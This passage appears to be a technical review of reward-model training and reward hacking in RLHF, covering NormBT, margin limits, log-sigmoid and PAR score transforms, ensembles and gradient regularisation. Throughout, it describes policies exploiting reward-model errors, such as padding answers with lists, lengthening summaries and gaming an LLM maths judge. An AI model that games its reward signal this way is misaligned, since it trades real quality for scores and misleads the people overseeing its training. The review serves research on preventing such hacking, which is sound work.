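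A reward model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every answer the same score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that when vision-language models score robots' behaviour, their scores can be accurate on average but change when someone rewords the instruction. Scores can also be systematically wrong even when they stay stable under rewording.

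### A one-letter bug

In code, a tiny change can make an answer worthless. Xie, Bai and colleagues give an example in *When Distance Distracts*. The task is to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number n that isn't itself prime. The correct program tries every j from 2 to n and keeps the largest one that divides n and is prime. The wrong program differs by one letter and checks whether n, rather than j, is prime. That check always fails, so the program returns 1 for every input, including 13,195, for which the correct answer is 29.

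The correct program and the broken version have exactly the same length, and a text embedding would probably place them very close together. reWordBench's code-shortening change renames variables and removes spaces without changing what the program does. By length, the correct program is therefore closer to the broken version than to a shortened copy that works.

Prompts with similar wording can also call for different answers. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) tests reward models with pairs of instructions that share much of their wording but differ in meaning. To pass, a model must score the answer written for the given instruction higher than the answer written for the other one.

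### Why similar pairs get weak updates

Xie and colleagues argue that the plain Bradley-Terry loss already neglects pairs like the two programs. For one pair, the length of the gradient with respect to all the network's weights is

‖∇L‖ = σ(−Δ) · ‖∇(r₁ − r₂)‖.

The factor σ(−Δ) is the prediction error. The other factor measures how strongly a change in the weights can alter the gap between the two scores. For the linear head, it equals the distance between the two hidden states, ‖h₁ − h₂‖. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues show that it is at most a constant times that distance, assuming that a change in the weights has similar effects on answers with nearby hidden states. When the hidden states are nearly identical, almost any update that raises one score also raises the other.

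An upper bound doesn't prove that distant pairs get large updates, so the paper also reports the correlation between the full factor and the distance. It was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.68 at first and 0.93 after some training. Among RewardBench's four categories, Reasoning had both the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

Suppose the hidden states of the two programs are 2 apart, and those of two chat answers are 20 apart. If the model is confidently wrong about the programs, σ(−Δ) is near 1 and the head's gradient has length about 2. The chat pair produces an equally large gradient when the model already ranks it correctly with 90% confidence.

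The effect on the margins is even more unequal. A gradient step on the head moves its weights in proportion to the distance between the two answers' hidden states, which changes the margin in proportion to the square of that distance. With equal prediction errors, a step widens the chat pair's margin 100 times as much as the programs' margin. The plain loss therefore already tends to give similar scores to answers with similar hidden states.

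### Reweighting the pairs

NormBT, the method in *When Distance Distracts*, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

L = −w log σ(Δ), with w = (running mean distance)/‖h₁ − h₂‖.

After each batch, the new running mean is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's average distance. The training code treats the weight w as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the network can't lower its loss just by changing w.

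If the running mean is 10, the programs get a weight of 5 and the chat pair gets a weight of 0.5. With equal prediction errors, both pairs then produce gradients of the same size on the head. The chat pair's margin still grows 10 times faster, down from 100 times faster without the weights. NormBT doesn't limit the margin on either pair, because each pair's loss keeps falling as its margin widens.

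The table gives RewardBench results for four combinations of base model and training data, with about 80,000 pairs in each dataset.

| Base model and data | Average, plain → NormBT | Reasoning, plain → NormBT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 → 73.57 | 75.41 → 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 → 76.96 | 71.70 → 76.93 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 78.63 → 80.12 | 77.46 → 80.71 |
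| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 80.31 → 81.48 | 67.05 → 74.60 |

The published average of 75.24 looks like an error, because the four category scores average 74.70. If so, the gain in that row is larger than reported.

In the first row, all of the improvement comes from Reasoning. Across five random seeds with 40,000 pairs, Reasoning improved by 5.2 ± 2.1 points. Among the pairs the two models ranked differently, NormBT's extra correct rankings were mostly on pairs with small distances, as Xie and colleagues' analysis predicts.

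It is less clear that NormBT makes reward models better at spotting bugs in general. RewardBench's Reasoning category includes the maths pairs in which Wu and colleagues found the format cue, so part of the gain could come from a stronger preference for boxed answers. On RM-Bench, maths accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.8%, but code accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. On another set of Python problems, accuracy was 56.1% with either loss.

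Without the running mean, the RewardBench average fell to 67.78, well below the plain loss's average. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the weights drifting as the typical distance between hidden states changes during training. Dividing by the raw distance probably also contributed, because it shrinks most updates, by a factor of about 10 in the example above. Their optimiser doesn't compensate for the smaller updates, and they don't report retuning the learning rate for this run.

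Two other measures of similarity scored below the plain loss's 72.25. Cosine similarity gave an average of 71.88, and the distance between hidden states averaged over all tokens gave 69.68. The distance at the last token probably works because it appears in the head's gradient, so it needn't be a good measure of how similar two texts are.

In a best-of-n test, the reward models chose among up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored NormBT's choices higher than those of models trained with the plain loss, label smoothing or rating margins. The gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, the source of the reward models' training pairs, so the test may partly measure how well they imitate that data. Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy on NormBT's scores.

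### A limit and a weight on the same pair

PCRM and NormBT treat the one-letter bug differently. With a length ratio of 1, PCRM's margin limit is about 5. Suppose the distance between the programs' hidden states is a fifth of the running mean, which makes NormBT's weight 5. The table gives the gradient of each loss with respect to the margin.

| Margin Δ | Plain loss | PCRM | NormBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
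| −2 | −0.88 | −0.88 | −4.40 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −2.50 |
| 2.5 | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| 5 | −0.01 | +0.50 | −0.03 |

PCRM hardly affects training while the model is still learning which program is correct, but it stops the margin from growing past about 2.5. NormBT strengthens the updates at every margin and never stops the growth.

PCRM could therefore still rank the programs correctly, but its preference for the working one could be too weak. Under the same settings, two chat answers with a length ratio of 0.5 could reach a margin of 7.5. With RLOO or PPO, a mild preference between a long answer and a short one could then influence the policy three times as much as the difference between a working program and one that never works.

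A developer could combine the two methods. If w multiplies PCRM's whole loss, the updates are larger, but the pair's margin approaches the same resting value. If w multiplies only the ranking term, the resting margin also rises, from 2.5 to about 3.4 in this example.

No experiment by Zhou and colleagues, by Xie and colleagues, or in the later work on margins discussed here combined a similarity-based limit with NormBT's weight. The closest experiment combined NormBT with label smoothing and reached a reasoning accuracy of 80.96, about the same as with NormBT alone, so a finite margin need not stop a reward model from learning fine distinctions. Xie and colleagues leave open how NormBT interacts with other regularisers.

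APLOT also favours similar pairs, but through a required margin, which it computes from the similarity of the answers and how poorly the model currently separates them. Trained with APLOT on 40,000 pairs, gemma-2b-it averaged 74.1 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for the plain loss. But Li and colleagues took the 64.5 from another paper. Xie and colleagues averaged 68.2 over five runs with the plain loss, using the same base model and the same number of pairs from the same collection.

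By APLOT's published formula, the required margin can't exceed 1/B for a batch of B pairs, which seems too small to explain the gain. The code may use a different scale, or the gain may have another cause.

### When a smaller margin is justified

Length alone doesn't justify a smaller margin on any of these tasks. *RewardBench 2* includes 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one and keep the spread among correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong ones. The correct answers "red" and "indigo" have a length ratio of 0.5 in letters, while "green" and the wrong answer "grey" have a ratio of 0.8. PCRM would therefore allow a wider margin between "red" and "indigo" than between "green" and "grey".

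In open-ended chat and summarisation, embedding similarity is reasonable weak evidence that two answers should get similar scores, since the UltraFeedback trend suggests that similar answers are usually close in quality. It is most useful for near-duplicates with noisy labels. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs also have small distances and that NormBT could amplify their noise. Embedding similarity is a poor basis for a limit in code, maths or factual questions, where one symbol, number or "not" can decide which answer is right.

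If two answers mean the same thing, a margin near zero between their scores is justified in any task, provided the developer can check that the meanings match. For code, the developer could run both programs on the same tests. In maths, matching final answers aren't enough if one solution contains a faulty step. For prose, a developer can generate paraphrases and check a sample, as Wu and colleagues did. Their benchmark includes no paraphrases of maths or code, where rewording could easily introduce an error.

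In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to respond to differences in relevant qualities and ignore other differences. A language model identifies which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, however similar the two texts are. In other training examples, two answers are paired with an unrelated question, so neither is useful, and the reward model learns to predict a tie. They report gains of up to 5.4% in average RewardBench accuracy and better robustness on reWordBench. The method depends on the language model correctly identifying which changes matter.

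If nobody can check the meaning, preference strength is still a better guide than wording. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also uses smaller margins for similar answers, but bases them on preference strength. With Chittepu and colleagues' method, an annotator could mark the preference for the correct program over the broken one as stronger than a mild preference between two chat answers, even though the programs differ by a single letter.

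## Does bounding the scores prevent reward hacking?

Bounding a reward model's scores can keep the gap between the scores of a working program and a broken one from growing too large, but the model may still score the broken one higher. In reward hacking, the policy exploits ranking errors like this. Bounding the scores reduces what the policy gains from such an error and can prevent training from collapsing, but it doesn't correct the error.

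### Scores that are too large and scores that are wrong

Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap. The reference policy writes an ordinary answer 79.9% of the time, a good one 20% of the time, and a long numbered list of general household tips 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 2 and 12, respectively. The list's score is far too large, and it ranks the worst answer first. The table shows how several changes to the scores affect the optimal policy.

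| Change | Scores (ordinary, good, list) | Probability of good answer, β = 1 | Probability of list, β = 1 | Probability of list, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 2, 12 | 0.01 | 0.99 | more than 0.9999 |
| Divide all scores by 4 | 0, 0.5, 3 | 0.29 | 0.02 | more than 0.9999 |
| Ceiling of 3 | 0, 2, 3 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ceiling of 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 0.65 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Correct the list's score | 0, 2, −1 | 0.65 | 0.0002 | less than 0.0001 |

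Dividing the scores by 4 makes the list rare at β = 1, but it also removes most of the good answer's advantage over the ordinary one. Capping them at 3 instead preserves that advantage and cuts the list's lead over the good answer from ten points to one. The list still has the highest score, so it again becomes the most common output when the KL penalty is weak, and best-of-n picks it whenever it appears among the samples.

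With a ceiling of 2, the good answer and the list get the same score, so the good answer stays 200 times as likely as the list at any β. However, this works only if the ceiling is no higher than the score of a good answer, which means better answers earn no extra reward. Correcting the list's score also works at every β, and it still lets better answers earn more.

### Limits on training pairs

PCRM, label smoothing and squared penalties constrain scores only on the answers in the preference data. The policy can write answers that differ from each other much more than those do, and the limit on the training margins doesn't apply to these new answers.

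Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.3 points for each item in a list, and the two answers in a training pair never differ by more than five items. Lists then contribute at most 1.5 points to any training margin, well below the 2.5 at which PCRM's margins settle for near copies. But a policy that writes a 60-item list gains 18 points from it. To bound the score of every possible answer, the developer has to limit the reward model's output, either inside the network or after training.

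### Over-optimisation curves

The standard way to study reward hacking comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). There, over-optimisation means optimising against a reward model so much that the true objective suffers, whereas Hong and colleagues use the word for a problem in reward-model training. Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of labels, so a "gold" reward model takes their place and labels the pairs used to train a second reward model, the proxy. The researchers then optimise answers against the proxy and score them with both models.

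The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

R(d) = d(α − γ log d), with d = √KL,

where R is the gain in gold score, KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and α and γ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/γ − 1). The gain is back to zero when d is e times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. If quality peaks at 10 nats, the policy is no better than at the start by about 74 nats.

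The effect of data is less clear than that of model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fits about as well, so the data don't favour the formula's exact shape.

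Rescaling the scores only moves the policy along the curve of answer quality against KL divergence. A ceiling on the scores changes the relative sizes of the score differences, so it could give better answers at the same KL divergence.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a ceiling from a different description of what policy training is for. They suppose that an answer is either good enough or not, and want a policy that reweights the reference policy by the probability of being good:

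π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).

The policy that maximises the usual objective is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(u(y)/β), where u is the score used in training. The two match if u is the log of the probability that the answer is good. Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if people would prefer it to some reference answer, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as σ(r − r_ref). The transformed score is therefore

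u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed and r − r_ref as the margin, so u never rises above zero. The slope of u is nearly 1 far below the reference point, 0.5 at the reference point and 0.018 four points above it. The policy therefore gains much more by improving a poor answer than by raising a good answer's score further.

Wang and colleagues consider two answers that would beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are 2.3 points apart, so at β = 1 training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer by 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, or that a person would find much difference between them if the reference answer is already good.

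The same arithmetic limits reward hacking. However high an answer's raw score, its bounded score can exceed that of an answer matching the reference by at most log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 1, the optimal policy can therefore at most double the odds of producing the first answer rather than the second. At β = 0.1, it can raise those odds about a thousandfold, so the KL penalty still matters.

The reference point has to suit the task. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the score of a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt. They estimated this percentile by sampling 64 answers per prompt, training models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assuming the scores were normally distributed. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt also removes the free constant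 C(x).

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a reward model of 220 million parameters, and a small PaLM 2 model as the policy. The policy was trained with PPO to convergence at several values of β. According to both a larger reward model and a separately prompted PaLM 2 model, policies trained on transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence, which rescaling alone could not have produced.

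Transforming the scores also reduced two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. At roughly equal KL divergence, fewer answers had very high or very low raw scores.

An ablation tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference point of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw scores.

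### Combining two bounded scores

The transformation is also useful when training a policy on two reward models. Suppose answer A beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while answer B does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to the same total, so training on their sum doesn't favour A. Adding the transformed scores multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, which favours A by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. This calculation assumes the judgements on the two qualities are independent for a given answer.

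The transformation doesn't affect best-of-n with one reward model, but with two it can change which answer has the highest total score. Wang and colleagues found that it improved best-of-n results too, with n up to 191. They attribute this gain mainly to the fairer combination of scores, since best-of-n stays too close to the original policy for much reward hacking.

### Preference as reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Their preference-as-reward method (PAR) samples M answers from the reference policy and gives the new answer the average of

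σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

This is the reward model's estimate of how often the new answer would beat an answer from the reference policy. PAR used ten reference answers by default, but one was enough for good results. The reference point is lower than Wang and colleagues' 85th percentile because the reference answers are ordinary ones. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference policy is therefore near the steepest part of the curve when training begins.

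| Score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | −8.0003 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | −4.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 4 | −0.018 | 0.982 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |

The log-sigmoid and PAR both flatten high scores, but only PAR also flattens low ones. If the reward model wrongly scores a good answer at −8, the log-sigmoid gives it a large penalty, while PAR gives it at most half a point less than a reference answer. However, PAR also gives little extra reward for a small improvement to a very bad answer.

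Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. After one epoch, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy's answers with those of the policy before PPO, whose own win rate counts as 50%. The table lists the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Average answer length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw scores | 0.1 | 2,008 |
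| Squared penalty in reward-model training | 0.0 | 1,868 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0 | 3,183 |
| Clipping around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7 | 1,073 |
| Rescaling to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had collapsed, so the table mostly shows which methods survive a full epoch and is weaker evidence of the best policy each could produce. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is keeping quality high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less.

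Of the methods in the table, only the squared penalty regularises the reward model's training loss as earlier sections describe. Fu and colleagues tested it at one weight, 0.005, and it didn't prevent the collapse. One setting can't rule out the approach, but the result fits the argument that limits on training pairs don't bound the scores of new answers.

The two running limits probably failed because they move with the policy. If the average score rises, a clipping range centred on it rises too, so the policy can keep increasing its score. A fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking in the same paper.

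### How much of the benefit comes from the curve?

Rescaling to the running minimum and maximum is linear at any moment, so it doesn't flatten high scores, yet it came within four points of PAR. Much of PAR's advantage over raw scores may therefore come from keeping the rewards small. Fu and colleagues also got better results from raw scores when they raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Their comparison of methods used a coefficient of 0.005 and did not match the policies by KL divergence, so we can't tell from it whether PAR's advantage comes from the shape of its curve or from a better balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

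A KL coefficient of 0.005 is too small for PAR's upper limit to protect the optimal policy. PAR's rewards differ by at most 1, but dividing that difference by 0.005 lets the optimal policy's odds between two answers differ from the initial policy's by a factor of up to e²⁰⁰. The protection must come from the training process, because the incentive to raise an answer's score further fades once it almost always beats the reference answer.

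Fu and colleagues attribute much of the reward hacking to PPO's value function, which learns badly when rewards are large. Their loss curves support this, but their theorem on the variance of the reward adds little. It guarantees only that the variance is below one million at their discount factor of 0.999, while a single final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

The results with other algorithms fit the value-function explanation better. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PAR clearly helped PPO and another algorithm that uses a value function, but it helped GRPO, which has none, less. However, GRPO already rescales the scores in each group, which could also explain the smaller benefit.

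The benefit also depended on the base model. With raw scores, PPO collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, whereas PAR kept the Llama policy's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward. Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 comparisons involving PAR policies and gave the policies win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. This agreement supports the automatic judge's figures for PAR, but the comparisons didn't test PAR against raw scores.

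The log-sigmoid's poor result here is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings, because the two experiments were set up differently. Wang and colleagues varied β and compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Fu and colleagues used one weak penalty and a fixed training length. Even so, the policy trained with the log-sigmoid won 47.6% of its comparisons, while the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1%.

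### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues tried to reduce the errors themselves by combining several reward models. If one model overrates a bad answer and the others don't, the average or median score stays reasonable. They trained each of the helpfulness and Reddit summary models with the centring penalty.

One study pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 sampled answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, on both the summarization and helpfulness tasks. The preference data had left the top-scoring answer largely undetermined.

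Each ensemble contained five models. For Reddit summaries, the largest models gave these win rates over the original policy in best-of-n:

- 90.0% for an ensemble with five different pretraining seeds;
- 87.3% for an ensemble with one pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds;
- 85.3% for a single reward model, on average.

A larger reward model scored these comparisons. It was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. A separately prompted PaLM 2 model also rated the ensembles above single models. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles with different pretraining seeds gave the best quality for a given KL divergence and had the fewest drops in the larger model's score.

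Some reward hacks persisted because all members of the ensemble shared the same error. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of answers contained lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After policy training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post.

The same thing happened with reward models that judged whether news summaries were factually consistent. Policies trained with them learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

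Centring the scores couldn't correct the ensemble members' shared bias towards lists. Capping the average score would have limited the reward for writing lists but not removed it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

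### Preserving what the language model already knows

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to make those extrapolations more accurate. A new reward head starts with random weights, and training it can distort useful features the language model learned earlier. Their method keeps the original text-generation head alongside the reward head. Both heads use the same hidden states, and training combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a text-generation loss. The simplest version, which trains the text head to make preferred answers more probable, was the most reliable.

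With 400,000 training pairs, this version raised gemma-2b-it's accuracy on familiar data from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness outside the training data, preserving the language features raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8%. Label smoothing, which limits the margins by giving each one a finite target, did not help on that test, scoring 72.1%.

Regularising the reward model's hidden states also improved the choice of answers. In best-of-n sampling with 7-billion-parameter reward models and n up to 405, the gold score rose by 1.5 points with regularisation and by 0.5 with the plain loss. In PPO, the gold score started falling early with the plain loss, but with regularisation it kept rising alongside the proxy score.

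In their main results, Yang and colleagues report accuracies and average scores but not the size of the margins. The text-generation loss might limit the margins indirectly, since it trains the hidden states to support text generation as well as to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. But smaller scores alone can't explain the gain in accuracy.

### Staying where the reward model has data

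Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, keep the policy away from answers where the reward model makes the most errors, without correcting the errors themselves. Their reward model also has a text head, which learns to predict the next token in the preference data. If the policy generates a token that the data doesn't support, according to this head's predictions, the method gives that continuation the lowest possible value during PPO. The values of supported continuations don't change.

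In theory, an unsupported token is one with zero probability. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the practical method needs a cut-off. The developer's choice of cut-off determines how much unfamiliar but good writing the method rules out.

Dai and colleagues tested the idea with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The smaller proxies matched its preferences on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers, but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported answers. Unsupported answers became more common as ordinary policy training continued. With the new method, they stayed rare and the gold score kept rising for all three proxy sizes tested.

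One of the baselines, constrained PPO, directly tests a ceiling: it is meant to keep the proxy score below the point where over-optimisation seems to begin. The proxy score stayed near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Answers with the same proxy score can differ in quality, so a policy can get worse without its proxy score rising.

The main experiments track average proxy and gold scores but don't measure the spread of the scores, and the method doesn't require that spread to be small. A supported answer with a score of 100 keeps its full score, even if the reward model has overrated it.

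### Looking for flat optima

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also change the policy's path. They subtract a penalty on the squared length of the policy's gradient, which favours flat optima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change its average score. They argue that hacks, such as a particular arrangement of brackets that fools a judge, often sit on sharp peaks.

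Ackermann and colleagues assume that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. If the reward model gives two similar answers very different scores, at least part of that gap must be an error. For example, if the reward model's gap is more than 3 points and the true gap is at most 0.5, their bound implies that each such pair adds at least 0.22 to the expected Bradley-Terry loss. The one-letter bug in the prime-factor program violates this assumption. They acknowledge that the assumption is doubtful for reasoning tasks, and their proof applies to continuous actions, not text.

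The method worked well in experiments with Qwen2.5 models trained on AlpacaFarm instructions. The strength of each regulariser was tuned separately, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared the policies' answers with reference answers.

| Policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

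The effect was larger on school maths problems with a language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answers and scored only from 1 to 5, but the policy still exploited it. Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues track the average score, the gradient's length, the sharpness of the optimum and the Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own answers, but not the size of the margins. The loss fell as the gradient became smaller. They interpret this as the reward model becoming more accurate on those answers, but smaller margins could also have lowered the loss. For a reward model that gets 70% of pairs right, shrinking every margin from 4 to 1 cuts the loss from about 1.22 to 0.61 without changing any rankings.

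The gradient penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by k multiplies the average score by k but the penalty by k², so a reward model with larger scores leads to stronger regularisation at the same setting. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could lead the policy to a flat region where the reward model is consistently wrong.
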